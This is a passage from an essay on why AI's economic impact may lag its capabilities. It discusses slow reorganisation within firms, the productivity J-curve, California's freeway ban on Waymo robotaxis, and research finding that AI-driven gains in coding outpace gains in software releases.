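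The benefit to blockchain may be modest, though. A signature can show which camera took a picture but not whether someone staged the scene, which is the last mile problem again. The newspaper doesn't need a blockchain if it trusts the camera maker's list of valid keys. A shared ledger would help if the newspapers, agencies and governments involved could not agree on who should keep that list.

### Slow firms and cautious regulators

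In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

Part of the delay comes from reorganising. Suppose an insurer with 100 claims staff assigns ten of them to redesign how the department works with AI. For a year, 90 people process claims, and measured output per employee falls by 10% because nobody counts the new design as output. If the department then processes 30% more claims than before, the investment was worthwhile, but the first year's figures show only the loss. Ruan (2026) calls this pattern the productivity J-curve, an idea from Brynjolfsson, Rock and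 Syverson, in the literature review *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*. It could be one reason why nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity.

Regulators can also hold AI back. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers.

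If that figure is right, keeping the cars off freeways may lead to more deaths, and regulators sometimes hold machines to a higher standard than people. But the ban was also a response to a real shortcoming. A human driver who meets a line of patrol cars knows not to go around them, and an average over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence of how a car will behave in a rare situation. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that Waymo had issued two safety recalls by the end of November, one without a fix. The case only partly supports Kapoor and colleagues, because better capabilities might have prevented the ban.

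It also shows how limited such a rule can be. A week after the ban, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million weekly rides on city streets.

The best reply to the worry that AI's economic effect will stay small is that one firm or worker can start using AI without waiting for anyone else. In the US, 16% of employees already use it daily. Binder expects general-purpose AI workers to spread more like skilled people joining the labour force than like cars or railways, which needed roads and tracks. A new company built around AI also has no old departments to redesign. However, Ruan's review cites a finding that growth from AI investment has mostly gone to larger firms, so easy access does not guarantee that small firms will benefit.

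Binder makes a similar argument about regulation. If one state bans robots, factories move to the next, and a country that bans them falls behind one that does not. This is persuasive for goods, which firms can make in one place and sell in another, but less so for services that people have to use where they are. A passenger in Los Angeles can't take a taxi in Arizona instead, and a patient usually sees a doctor who holds a local licence. Rules could keep AI out of a few services in some places for as long as voters wanted, but elsewhere slow institutions would only delay the economic effect.

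Slow institutions can delay a useful technology, but blockchain is a weak example of this. The CHESS ledger would have brought brokers little benefit even if it had launched on time.

### More code than products

Software is the best place to see whether AI's work reaches customers, because programmers have used AI the most. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

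The bottleneck formula can account for these figures if coding makes up about 36% of the cost of getting a product out, and the rest is work such as deciding what to build, testing it and supporting users. Writing 2.8 times as much code would then raise releases by 30% if everything else stayed the same, and even free and unlimited code would raise them by only 56%. With an elasticity of 0.3, the limit would be about 35%, and developers would almost have reached it. These figures are rough because the 180% is the top of a range, but they show how a very large gain in one task can become a small one in the finished product.

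*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at one company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

This result is more favorable to AI than the release figures, because the firm would probably have had to undo more of the extra changes if they had been careless. But a developer whose manager counts pull requests can submit one change as two, and some faults take years to appear. More importantly, a pull request is an intermediate step, so a firm can accept twice as many changes without selling more software.

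Some of the gap should close with time, because firms are starting to use AI for testing and support as well, and a program started this year may not go on sale until next year. Code that a company writes for its own use never appears as a release, though it may still save the company money.

Downloads may be a harder limit, because people have only so many hours to use apps. Ten times as many games would not lead to ten times as much playing. This could limit entertainment and consumer apps, but it should matter much less for the automation argument, which is mainly about work that already has a buyer. An insurer, for example, already needs its claims processed, and automation only has to do that for less money.

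Of the four obstacles, this one makes AI look most like blockchain today. Lines of code and pull requests, like stablecoin transaction totals, can mislead because they are easy to count and easy to produce. Counts of claims settled, patients treated or houses surveyed per hour of paid work would be harder to inflate and would show whether AI was changing the sectors that pay for the work.
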